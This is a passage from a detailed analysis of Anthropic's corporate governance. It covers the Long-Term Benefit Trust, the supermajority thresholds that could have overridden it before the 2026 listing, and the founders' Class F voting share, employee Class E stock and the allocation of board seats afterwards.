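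Trustees also depend on Anthropic for much of what they know about its models, and presumably for their pay. Outside directors of ordinary companies have the same problem, but stockholders can vote them out if they become too close to management. Normally, only the other trustees can remove a trustee, and they depend on the company in the same way.

### Fewer specialists in AI safety

In 2023 Anthropic described the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The cover of its prospectus names those four fields as the expertise the trust is intended to have. But when Bernanke joined in July 2026, the company summarized the trustees' experience as "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics", leaving out AI safety. Cuéllar, the trust's lawyer, has left, and Stubbs, a physicist, has joined.

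Christiano was the only one of the nine trustees whose career was in technical AI safety research. If he left in April 2024, the trust had been without such a specialist for about two and a half years when Anthropic described the trust's intended expertise to investors. The word "intended" makes the description defensible, but a reader of the cover could easily assume that at least one trustee had that expertise.

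A critic could see the change as a loss of purpose. Anthropic created the trust to deal with catastrophic risks, and its first members included people who had worried about those risks before most of the public had heard of them. Their successors are eminent in other fields. Bernanke joined the month after Anthropic submitted its confidential prospectus, and Stubbs joined five days before it published one. Famous and respectable names were especially useful then, because the company was seeking investors. Such trustees may be more inclined to trust an impressive management and less able to notice when a safety test proves very little.

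The more favourable interpretation is that the trust has broadened as Anthropic's effects on the world have, since AI models can threaten national security by breaking into computer systems and affect the economy by replacing office workers. Shah made this argument when he announced Cuéllar's appointment, saying the trust needed leaders who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between nations. The newer trustees also built their reputations independently of Anthropic and effective altruism. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and if he resigned in protest, investors and politicians would pay attention.

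Both interpretations are partly right. The newer trustees come from outside the founders' old circle, which should make it easier for them to disagree with the founders, though Cuéllar's new job shows that this distance can shrink quickly. They are also less equipped to question technical claims about safety.

Stubbs may help more than his field suggests. He belonged to one of the teams that discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he is a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on defence and technology. According to Kahn, he has also written about how to reproduce AI-assisted research when a model gives different answers to the same question. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour involves the same difficulty, because a model that refuses a harmful request today may comply with it tomorrow. Stubbs is well qualified to ask how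 many times the researchers ran a test and what would have counted as failure, but he would still need a specialist to tell him whether it was the right test.

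## How stockholders could override the trust before the listing

Trustees choose their own successors, so Anthropic's stockholders could not vote a trustee out. Before the listing, however, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust or take away its powers without the trustees' consent. From late November 2025, this took 85% of the voting shares, or large majorities within separate groups of stockholders. Changes to the charter also needed approval from three quarters of the board. Based on the prospectus's figures, outside investors could not have met either stockholder threshold if all seven founders had opposed them. There is no public sign that anyone tried to override the trust this way.

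### Amendments with and without the trustees

Morley and colleagues write that the same amendment rules covered the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company. A change that materially affected the trust normally needed the trustees' consent, but a supermajority of stockholders could approve one without it.

Anthropic called this exception a "failsafe" and justified it in 2023 on the grounds that the trust was an experiment. The company wanted the arrangement to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but thought people rarely get something so new right on the first try. It compromised by requiring a larger majority as the trust's power grew, because by then the trust would have more experience and need fewer corrections.

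That explains why the trust needed a way to change, but it is a weaker reason for letting stockholders change it alone, since trustees would presumably agree to correct an obvious mistake. The failsafe matters only when they refuse. Trustees who kept electing incompetent directors might refuse, and they could also keep choosing like-minded successors without any voter being able to stop them. But trustees might also refuse because they are doing their job and stockholders dislike what they lose as a result. A high threshold can't separate these cases, though it makes it more likely that people with different interests have reached the same view.

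### What the charter required

The charter called the stockholder vote needed to override the trust the "Transfer Approval Threshold". AI Lab Watch published the threshold's wording in 2024. Stockholders could meet it with approval from each of three groups voting separately, or through a single count of all the voting stock. The threshold rose one year after the last stage of the trust's phase-in began.

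| Requirement | Until late November 2025 | From late November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group vote: founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Group vote: Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Group vote: other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Single count: all voting stock | At least 75% | At least 85% |

The group vote could be much easier to win than the single count. Suppose there were 1,000 votes, with 400 held by the founders, 50 by Series A investors, 300 by other preferred holders and 250 by employees. Before November 2025, the group vote would have required 201 founder votes, 26 Series A votes and 151 votes from the other preferred holders, which is 378 votes, or 38% of the total. The employees' votes would not have mattered, because the founders' shares were the only common stock in the group vote. After November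 2025, it would have required 300 founder votes, 25 Series A votes and 225 votes from the other preferred holders, or 55% of the total. The single count would have required 750 votes before November 2025 and 850 after.

Anthropic's 2023 account mentioned only "sufficiently large supermajorities", which does not fit a rule that simple majorities of three groups could satisfy. AI Lab Watch said the description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to these provisions, and suggested that Anthropic might have been describing the trust agreement instead.

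The group vote had one advantage for the trust, because different kinds of stockholder had to agree and nobody could win it by buying only one kind of share. According to a comment under AI Lab Watch's post, the Series A investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the risks of AI. Early backers like him could block a group vote if they held enough of the Series A stock, but they had no veto over the single count.

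Both methods excluded non-voting preferred stock, and the single count also excluded any votes attached to the trust's own Class T stock. The percentages applied to all outstanding voting stock, not just the votes cast, so not voting had the same effect as voting no.

The March 2025 charter kept these thresholds. Anthropic amended the charter again in May and September 2026 and may have changed the thresholds then, before a different override took effect with the listing.

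### Three quarters of the board

AI Lab Watch read the charter as also requiring at least 75% of the board to approve any change to its articles on Class T stock or on amendments. The table applies that rule to the directors serving at each date.

| Period | Directors serving | Votes needed | Directors elected by the trust | Could they block a change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 to 29 May 2024 | 4 | 3 | 0 | No |
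| 29 May 2024 to 28 May 2025 | 4 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 28 May 2025 to 13 February 2026 | 5 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 13 February to 14 April 2026 | 6 | 5 | Probably 3 | Yes |
| 14 April 2026 until Kreps left | 7 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| After Kreps left | 6 | 5 | Probably 3 | Yes |

The trust's delay in filling its second seat may therefore have made it easier to override. For a year, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi made up exactly 75% of the serving directors, so they could have approved a change over Jay Kreps's objection unless the rule counted all five seats.

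Once two directors elected by the trust were serving, the failsafe became hard to use when stockholders most needed it. If they wanted to override the trust because of something its directors had done, some of those directors would have had to approve the charter change. A commenter under AI Lab Watch's post asked how stockholders could call such a vote after the trust had elected three of the five directors. Under Delaware's default rule they couldn't, because the board must propose a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it.

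The trust's directors would not necessarily have protected it, since they might have concluded in good faith that the trust was doing harm.

The trust agreement may have been easier to change than the charter. According to AI Lab Watch, the 75% rule gave strong protection against charter amendments but not necessarily against changes to the agreement, and Morley and colleagues describe the failsafe only as a stockholder vote. If changing the agreement did not require board approval, a large enough majority of stockholders could have changed how trustees were chosen without changing the Class T stock.

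Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights, which would let the trustees block the override. The trust agreement may have prevented this by requiring them to vote yes, or to transfer the stock to a new holder, once other stockholders had met the threshold. The name "Transfer Approval Threshold" is weak evidence for the second possibility.

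### Who could block a vote

A proposal that needs 85% of the counted votes fails if holders of just over 15% withhold their support. With 1,000 votes, 151 are enough to block it, because only 849 remain and it needs 850. If the proposal needs 75%, blocking it takes just over 25%, or 251 votes.

The seven founders together could block an override that required 85% approval. Financial Express, citing the amended prospectus, listed their holdings at 30 September 2026, which add up to about 1.70 billion Class A shares. Each founder had 3.6% or 3.7% of that class before the offering, so together they had about a quarter. Five of them would have had about 18%, enough to block, while four would have fallen just short.

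These are estimates, because the prospectus uses the share classes created for the listing. The founders' total also includes about 20 million options and stock units, which carry no votes until they become shares. They are too few to change the result at 85%, but they leave the result at 75% uncertain. The 75% threshold had already lapsed by 2026. The founders' share was probably larger while that threshold applied, because Anthropic later sold a lot of new stock to investors.

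In the group vote after November 2025, any two founders could have stopped a change. The seven founders held nearly equal stakes, so five of them together held only about 72% of the founders' stock, short of the 75% required.

The founders were much further from winning a vote by themselves. They would have needed four fifths of everyone else's votes to reach 85% in the single count, and the support of both sets of preferred stockholders in the group vote.

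Employees could have helped the founders block a change, but the ownership figures don't show how many votes they had. They may have had few votes compared with their financial stake. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, had 9.5 million shares on paper, according to Financial Express, but held only 153,960 outright and the rest as options. Even if other employees owned more of their shares outright, founders and employees could not have won the single count on their own unless outside investors held less than 15% of the votes, which is unlikely after so many funding rounds.

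Outside investors needed roughly 1 billion shares, worth about $83 billion at the offer price, to block a vote at the 85% threshold. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives the stakes of the two largest outside investors, Amazon and Google, whose shares did not vote. The prospectus does not name other investors with less than 5% unless they were selling shares in the offering. Asianet Newsable collected press estimates of $17 billion for ICONIQ Capital's stake, more than $14 billion for Menlo Ventures' and $7 billion for Spark Capital's. Together, those three would have had less than half of the shares needed to block a vote, even if all their shares could vote.

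The failsafe, meant to protect stockholders from the trust, protected investors only when enough founders agreed with them. The greater danger to the trust was founders and investors acting together. If the trust's directors had dismissed Dario Amodei, the other founders might have joined investors in trying to bring him back, as OpenAI's staff and investors did for Sam Altman. Even then, a charter change would have needed votes from some of the directors who had dismissed him.

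### What Amazon and Google could do

Amazon and Google had the most money at stake but no votes in the override. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes them as companies that rent Anthropic its chips, resell its models and sell competing AI. After the offering, Amazon had 14.7% of the company's stock and Google 13.7%, all in Class N shares. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that these shares carry economic rights but generally no votes.

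Because only voting stock counted, the founders had a veto and Amazon and Google did not. The founders owned about 13% of all shares, based on post-offering figures. If every share had counted, they could not have blocked an 85% vote alone, while Amazon and Google together could have blocked a vote at either threshold. Amazon also holds notes whose conversion into stock would raise its stake to 23.8%, but the notes are debt and carry no vote.

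The vote count could still have changed. According to Anthropic, the Class N stock adopted for the listing generally becomes voting stock when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If the earlier non-voting stock worked the same way, a sale by Amazon could have created many new votes. Anthropic could also have issued voting shares to friendly investors, diluting the votes of anyone who wanted to block a change. The 2024 charter gave the trust five days' notice of a sale or transfer of half or more of the total voting power. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a 2% threshold, though it said it did not know how much trouble that would cause the company.

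### Enforcing the trust agreement

The company and large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement in court without a supermajority. AI Lab Watch at first thought this sounded like an easy way for them to subvert the trust. It later reported that an unnamed independent person had called the clause normal in Delaware and relevant only if the trust broke the rules. AI Lab Watch had not verified this and remained somewhat suspicious.

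The reassuring reading is probably right, because an enforcer asks a court to apply the agreement as written, not to rewrite it. If a court removed a trustee for a breach, the others would presumably choose a successor, and the trust would keep its right to elect directors. One commenter in the 2024 debate wondered whether enforcers could also dissolve the trust. The lawyers' account doesn't suggest that they could, but the answer depends on the agreement's terms.

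Lawsuits could still put pressure on trustees. If trustees replaced two directors to stop a release that investors expected to earn billions, the investors could sue, arguing that the trustees had ignored the part of their duty that concerns profit. Trustees who had weighed the lost profit would have a good defence, but they would have to fight the lawsuit alongside their full-time jobs.

Amazon and Google might have been able to bring such a case. Morley and colleagues describe the test for stockholders as a percentage of the company's equity, not of its votes, so non-voting stock could have qualified unless the agreement was narrower than their summary. The required percentage and holding period are not public. Another commenter suggested that the holding period was meant to deter activist investors, who might otherwise buy a large stake, push for higher profits and sell once the price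 rose.

### The voting agreement

A commenter under AI Lab Watch's post noticed that the charter seemed to allow the stockholders' voting agreement, a contract about how they would vote, to cover Class T stock, and asked whether this gave anyone the power to direct the trust's vote. If someone had that power, the trustees might have had to elect that person's choice of director, and stockholders would have had little need to override the trust. Public evidence doesn't show whether the agreement bound the Class T stock. Anthropic and its lawyers have consistently said that the trustees choose directors themselves, which makes a general power to direct their vote unlikely. A narrower commitment, such as a promise not to obstruct a sale of the company, would fit those descriptions.

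The agreement's definition of a founder could also have affected the group vote if a founder left the company or gave away shares. The amendment rules that Morley and colleagues describe covered agreements between the trust and the company, but may not have covered a contract among stockholders. If not, the parties to that contract could have changed who counted as a founder without asking the trustees.

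### Was the trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, raised the problem in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (May 2024), before he had obtained the charter. He argued that nobody outside the company could judge the failsafe without knowing its thresholds and who held the votes. He thought a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might control enough shares to reach a supermajority easily. Even if they never used that power, he also thought, the threat of it could stop the trustees from doing anything investors disliked.

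He also argued that Anthropic was probably keeping the details back because they would look bad, since publishing a percentage would have very little downside. One commenter suggested instead that the trust might be so strong that publicity would frighten investors, especially after the crisis at OpenAI. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic sometimes boasted of the trust's independence and of some investors' dislike of it. Another commenter expected that major investors already knew the details. These replies weaken the alternative explanation, but they don't show that the details were bad, because companies often keep contracts private out of habit.

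The sharpest disagreement was over the word "powerless". One commenter called it a huge overstatement because a power with limits is still a power, as with an American president's veto, which Congress can sometimes override. The commenter argued that the trust would be powerless only if investors could trivially prevent it from putting the mission ahead of their returns, for example by a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5%. Others pointed to OpenAI, whose directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. The commenter answered that they might have succeeded in slightly different circumstances, since prediction markets had put the chance of Altman's return much lower than 90% in the days after his dismissal, and below 50% for long periods. Another participant objected that those odds reflected only the traders' uncertainty, and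 that the board might have been certain to fail.

The charter settled part of this argument, because a simple majority of all stockholders could not remove the trust's powers. Non-voting stock did not count, so Amazon and Google were not a concern, at least in a vote. But until November 2025, the stockholder vote required only simple majorities in three groups. That came closer to meeting the commenter's test for a powerless trust than the commenter expected. The board requirement and the founders' separate vote kept the override from being trivial.

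In June 2024, Stein-Perlman called the absence of anything bad in the charter a small reason for optimism, but until November 2025 he thought the threshold for overriding the trust was "pretty low". After looking further into who held the shares, he tentatively called it "super reasonable", though he still worried about the trust agreement and the vacant trustee seats. By late 2025, criticism of the March 2025 charter in the same online circles concerned the chief executive's tie-breaking vote and the stricter approval rule for some board decisions. One reader of the charter thought these were less worrying than the trustees' limited engagement and expertise in AI safety.

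Anthropic's staff said little in reply. Stein-Perlman reported that Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an employee, expected the company to publish more about its governance, which it did in the prospectus more than two years later. Another participant had asked staff many times to clarify various commitments, and said they had always answered that they could not and that people should rely on official publications.

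No public account describes an attempt to override the trust. Anthropic did change the trust's rights before the listing, by enlarging the board and combining the Class T shares into one, but the trust kept its right to elect a majority of directors, so the trustees probably consented. The lack of a reported attempt is weak evidence that stockholders were content to leave the trust alone, because its appointees were not a majority of the board until April 2026 and investors had little reason to oppose the trust when it had not yet harmed their interests. Outsiders also could not have seen whether the threat of an override ever made a trustee hold back.

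## How founders, employees and the trust share power in the listed company

When Anthropic listed its shares, it gave its seven co-founders a majority of the general stockholder vote and left the trust with the right to fill most of the board's seven seats. The trust can fill three of those seats freely, but for a fourth it reportedly needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Founders and employees together may also be able to overrule the trust. Before the listing, overruling it also required the votes of outside investors.

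### Five classes of stock

The Securities and Exchange Commission declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026). Trading began the next day as scheduled, and the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offering was due to close on 20 November. Anthropic planned to issue the founders' special share immediately before closing and to authorise the employees' stock at closing, so the new voting arrangements probably took effect a day after trading began.

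| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders, employees and other stockholders | One per share, but together only 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters only | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
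| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors; no general vote | None |

If Amazon and Google sold all their Class N shares to unaffiliated buyers, turning them into Class A stock, the number of Class A shares would rise from roughly 8 billion to almost 12 billion. Every other Class A holder's vote would shrink by about a third, but the founders' 50.1% would not change. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund. Those shares have no general vote, so whoever runs the fund cannot use them to help either side in a dispute.

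### How Founder LLC decides its vote

The founders' special share, Class F, was a late addition. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of Anthropic's seven drafts, the first draft had no such share and left control with the trust. The founders would have voted only their Class A stock, about 21% of the class after the offering if roughly 8 billion Class A shares are outstanding. Outside stockholders could have outvoted them and chosen every director the trust did not. The Class F share gave that power to the founders instead.

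The share carries 501 votes for every 499 attached to Class A stock, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. The seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds the share. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, as Financial Express reports, regardless of their stakes in Anthropic, which are nearly equal. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four can therefore direct all 50.1% of the votes. The prospectus says people often call Benjamin Mann a co-founder, but he is not a member of Founder LLC and has no say in how the share is used.

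If four of the seven founders want to replace a director, and the other three and every outside stockholder oppose them, the four win by roughly 56% to 44%. They have the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote and about another 6% through their own Class A stock, although they own only about 7% of the company.

If the founders cannot form a majority, Founder LLC must divide the share's votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. With seven members that should be rare, since a yes-or-no vote cannot tie unless somebody abstains. A tie can happen more easily with six. If they split three to three over a merger and Class A holders vote 60% in favour, the LLC casts 60% of its votes for the merger, which passes by the same margin as if the founders' share did not exist. Legal 500's lawyer had not expected the public to get the deciding vote, and thinks the rule answers the first question that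 advisers to institutional investors will ask. The rule also gives founders a reason not to compromise with their colleagues if they expect outside investors to agree with them.

The Class F share has no expiry date. It ends only after the LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days, so at least five must leave. As founders leave, fewer people are needed for a majority of the LLC's members. Three would be enough if five members remained, and if only three remained, two people could control most of the general vote indefinitely.

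Lichtenberg writes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares, well above the 80% that all the founders have pledged, and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven founders did this, they would together own about 0.3% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general vote, plus a little from their remaining shares.

### What the 50.1% covers

The Class F share carries votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of every director except the Class T directors. It gives the founders the deciding vote on stockholder proposals, such as a pension fund's request that Anthropic publish more about its safety tests. The founders could also block a merger that needs stockholder approval, or approve one that the board has proposed.

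The Class F share doesn't let the founders vote in Class T elections or run the company directly. The board must approve a merger before stockholders vote on it, so a buyer who persuaded four founders would still have to persuade a majority of the directors. The founders also couldn't use the Class F share alone to take away the financial rights of Class A stock while leaving those of Class N intact, because Class A holders would have their own vote on that change.

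### The election and removal of each director

Stockholders generally elect three of the seven directors, and the founders decide those elections with their 50.1% of the vote. At the listing, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and, almost certainly, Yasmin Razavi, the investor from Spark Capital, held these seats. Under Delaware's ordinary rules, any four founders could remove any of the three, including Dario Amodei, without giving a reason.

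Razavi's position has changed the most. The prospectus cover describes only Class T directors and directors elected by the general vote, so the investors' seat she probably held appears to have ended with the listing. To stay on the board, she now needs the support of four founders, and Spark's stake is not enough to keep her there.

The trust elects the remaining four directors, but Head Topics reported in November that it needs the nominating committee's consent to appoint or remove the seventh. Anthropic's cover says the trust "generally" elects and removes the Class T directors, which allows for such an exception but doesn't describe it.

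| Seats | Who elects | Who can remove without cause | Directors at the listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 general | All voting stockholders; the founders decide | The same | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi |
| 3 Class T | The trust alone | The trust alone | Filled from Hastings, Narasimhan and probably Liddell, possibly with one vacancy |
| 1 Class T, the seventh director | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | The same | The remaining trust appointee, or vacant |

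It is unclear which Class T seat Jay Kreps vacated when he resigned. If it was one of the three unconditional seats, the trustees can fill it at will, but cannot freely remove the serving director who then holds the seventh seat. If he held the seventh seat, the trustees need the committee's consent to fill it, but can replace all three of their serving directors at will.

The consent rule makes a sitting seventh director hard to remove. The founders cannot remove the director because the seat belongs to the trust, and the trust needs the committee's consent to do so. Since directors normally stay until someone elects a successor, a committee that liked the incumbent could keep them in place by rejecting every replacement, unless the charter limits how long it can do so. The seventh director may be the most independent person on the board, since neither side can remove them alone.

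### What happens if the trust and the founders disagree

On a full board of seven, the three directors whom the trust chose freely might want to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive while the three elected by the founders oppose it. The seventh director would then decide. Even if Amodei left the room because of his conflict of interest, the motion would still need four votes from the remaining six directors.

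The trustees could replace any of their three directors who wavered, but they would still have only three directors on their side. If the seventh director sided with Amodei, the trustees could do nothing about it without the committee.

If the seventh seat is empty, the trust's three directors and the other three can each block a motion, but neither group can pass one alone. Which side benefits depends on whether management needs the board's approval. The trust's directors could block an acquisition that required a board vote. But executives may be able to release a model without one, and the trust's directors would then need a fourth vote to stop them, even though the trust was created to restrain the company in an emergency. The trust's position would be weaker still if the listing charter has kept the chief executive's tie-breaking vote.

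A founder-controlled committee that wanted to help management in this kind of dispute could withhold its consent and leave the seat empty, without having to find a friendly director.

### A controlled company

Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" when one person, group or company has more than half of the votes for directors. Such a company can skip some of the exchange's independence rules, including the rule that independent directors should choose or recommend board candidates. Anthropic used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, KSL reported.

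KSL and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* both attribute Anthropic's controlled-company status to the trust's right to elect a majority of the board. On that basis, Anthropic would have qualified without the Class F share, although the founders' 50.1% of the vote gives it a second claim to the exemption. Legal 500's lawyer instead ties the status to the founders' votes, arguing that Anthropic issued the Class F share before closing so that it would be a controlled company from the moment of listing.

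Because the trust has power over the board, the company is exempt from a rule that would have kept its president off the nominating committee. That committee must consent to the trust's choice of seventh director, so the exemption gives the president a say in that choice.

How the founders would control the committee is less clear. Dario and Daniela Amodei are the only founders on the board, so founders could form a majority only on a committee of three or fewer. Control might instead mean that the directors whom the founders elect, including Razavi, hold most of its places. A board can normally change its committees by an ordinary vote. If Anthropic's can, the trust's three directors could put different people on the committee, but only with the vote of the seventh director, whose seat the committee protects.

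### Changing or ending the trust's powers

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's but don't think it removed the conflict between mission and profit. In its June 2026 account of their paper, Fortune called the stockholders' power to override the trust a kill switch. At that time, any override had to include outside investors. In Mowshowitz's reading of the listing documents, though, the founders will largely run Anthropic through their Class F share, and "with the employees they can overrule" the trust.

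His reading has three parts, and the evidence is not equally good for each.

The founders probably cannot override the trust alone. The 50.1% applies to matters that go to stockholders generally, but the trust would have its own class vote on any amendment to remove the Class T rights. An override therefore needs its own clause in the charter. For example, the clause could end the Class T rights automatically if certain other stockholders vote to end them. The trust would have no veto because this would not require an amendment.

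Class E stock is the best evidence that the employees' votes count. It pays nothing and carries no vote in ordinary elections, and Anthropic will not issue it to the founders. Anthropic would have little reason to create such stock except to give employees a separate vote on a few important questions, and the future of the trust is an obvious candidate. This is a strong inference, but it is unconfirmed because Anthropic mentions "certain limited matters" on the cover without listing them.

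Public stockholders' votes don't count toward an override, but this is the least certain point and the one that makes the most difference. If Class A holders must also approve an override, founders and employees could start one but could not be sure of completing it.

An example shows how much that last point can affect a vote. Suppose all seven founders want to end the trust's right to elect directors. Anthropic has issued 5,000 Class E votes, and employees cast 3,500 of them in favour. Among the Class A shares that the founders do not own, 30% support the change. The thresholds in the table are assumptions, not the charter's terms. The 85% figure is the threshold that applied before the listing, when all voting stock was counted together.

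| Assumed rule | Votes in favour | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founder LLC and two thirds of Class E must each approve | Founder LLC approves; 70% of Class E | Passes |
| 85% of the general vote must approve | 50.1% from Class F, 10.5% from the founders' Class A stock and 11.8% from other Class A holders, or 72.4% | Fails |
| 85% of the general vote and two thirds of Class E must both approve | 72.4% and 70% | Fails |

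Under the 85% rule, founders voting together would need about 62% of everyone else's Class A votes. Employees hold some of those votes, but probably not enough. Mowshowitz's reading is therefore correct only if the rules require separate approval by the founders and employees, or if the count gives Class E a great deal of weight. Separate approval is more likely because Class E has a limited purpose, so he is probably right about who holds the power. The thresholds determine how hard that power is to use. A rule that required approval from 90% of employees would protect the trust far better than one that required half.

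It also matters who can propose an override. If the board must propose it, the trust's three directors could block it while the seventh seat was empty, and the founders would need the seventh director's vote once someone filled the seat. If founders and employees can start the process themselves, the trust's directors could not stop it. In either case, the trustees could probably act first. They hold a single share and, unless the charter forbids it, could replace a director by written consent the same day, whereas a vote of several thousand employees takes time to organise.

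Employees would gain less than outside investors from removing a trust that costs investors money, so giving employees a role helps the trust in that respect. Class E has no economic rights, and many of Anthropic's staff may have joined because of its stated mission. But they also work for the founders, and many own Class A stock or options. OpenAI's staff had no formal vote when they backed Sam Altman against the board, but Anthropic's employees might have one in the same situation.

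### After the founders leave, or if the Class T stock is lost

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. When the Class F share ends, Class A holders will elect the three general directors, with one vote per share. The trust will keep its four seats because the Class T share has no expiry date. It is less certain what will happen to the committee's consent, but without founders, nobody obvious would be left to use it against the trust.

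KSL reports that Anthropic's board will also divide into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year for a three-year term. With seven seats, the groups would have two, two and three members. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement because it makes directors slower to respond to stockholders. Anthropic has chosen it because that slower response makes a hostile takeover harder.

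While the trust keeps its seats, the staggered elections add only a little protection. An investor who bought every Class A share could elect at most three of the seven directors, and would have to wait for their elections. If the Class T stock no longer existed, that investor could eventually elect all seven. Because directors are elected in groups of two, two and three, winning a majority would take at least two annual meetings. That would give the board more than a year to find another buyer or persuade stockholders to change their minds.

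The table shows who would probably choose the board in each case. In the rows without Class T stock, the right to fill its seats is assumed to pass to stockholders generally.

| Class F share | Class T stock | Who would choose most directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | In force | The trust, with founder influence over one of its four |
| Ended | In force | The trust |
| In force | Lost | The founders, who could elect all seven |
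| Ended | Lost | Class A holders, over at least two annual meetings |

The third row shows why the override matters so much to the founders. If the trust lost its stock while the Class F share remained in force, four founders could choose the whole board. Their 50.1% would also keep Anthropic a controlled company.

Anthropic told investors that it had planned for the loss of the Class T stock in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have a public benefit duty, but this would matter less than it sounds, because directors chosen by an owner indifferent to the public benefit would decide how to weigh it against other interests.

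### The company's case for founder control

Anthropic argues in an early copy of its prospectus, quoted by The Straits Times, that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The newspaper adds that the seven have stayed together since they founded the company. Founders who do not answer to the market can accept a loss for the sake of safety without worrying that investors will replace the directors who agreed to it. Supporters of founder control at other companies make a similar argument about long-term plans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

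The Class F share also lets Anthropic's founders give shares to charity without weakening their control. If votes followed ownership, they would have to choose between keeping their pledge to give and protecting the mission. Dario Amodei would also have few votes to begin with, because he owns only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades.

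The design also spreads power more widely than at SpaceX and Meta, the companies Anthropic is usually compared with. Elon Musk alone holds most of the power at SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg has special voting shares at Meta. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to direct the Class F share, and any four of the others can outvote him. This gives him less formal power over the stockholder vote than Anthropic's publicity might suggest. But the founders are close colleagues who have worked together for years, so they are not much of an outside check.

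Anthropic could also cite the record of other technology companies with more than one class of stock. According to Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had such a structure. Lichtenberg reports that, since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. This answers the fear that founder control must be bad for investors, but it doesn't show that founder control causes the better returns, because founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand it. Three years is also too short to test a share with no expiry date.

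### Objections from investors, scholars and safety advocates

The most common objection is that investors are paying for a company they cannot influence. Michael Hiltzik, the Los Angeles Times columnist, writes that public stockholders will have "zero voice" in how Anthropic is run. He is nearly right, since Anthropic warns Class A holders that they generally cannot affect a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". But they would decide a vote if the founders were deadlocked, and they can sue over the public benefit duty if they own enough stock.

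Legal 500's lawyer replies that this is a fair bargain, because Anthropic disclosed the terms on the cover and buyers could pay less if they disliked them. That argument works for investors who choose their own stocks, but it is weaker for people who invest through index funds, which must buy whatever their index contains. Intropic, a firm that studies index funds' purchases, estimates that by the end of the year they will account for up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered, according to Khaleej Times.

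Investors can also give useful advice. The Straits Times reports that Meta stockholders tried for years to raise children's safety at the company's annual meetings. Meta resisted, then agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue. Anthropic's structure protects its founders from investors like these, who want more attention to public harm, as much as from investors who want faster growth.

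In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, and that their votes do not shrink when their financial stakes do. This conflict concerns scholars of corporate governance. Normally a founder who makes a bad decision loses money in proportion to their power, but founders who had given away most of their shares would lose very little. Anthropic sees this as freedom to put the mission first, but it also lets founders make mistakes whose losses fall mostly on other people. An expiry date on the founders' voting power would limit the damage, or at least require them to ask stockholders for more time.

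Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust has a limited ability to hold Anthropic accountable on matters such as AI safety. The rules for the seventh director support his view. The trust has more formal authority than an advisory board, but its majority of seats does not guarantee it a majority of votes.

Safety advocates worry instead that the founders' judgement may be part of the risk. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also finds that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A founder who thinks Anthropic must stay at the frontier to make AI safe could sincerely believe that each faster release serves the mission. If four founders agreed, the Class F share would protect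 them from investors who objected, and the trust could intervene only with the seventh director's vote.

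## What the trust is told and asked about

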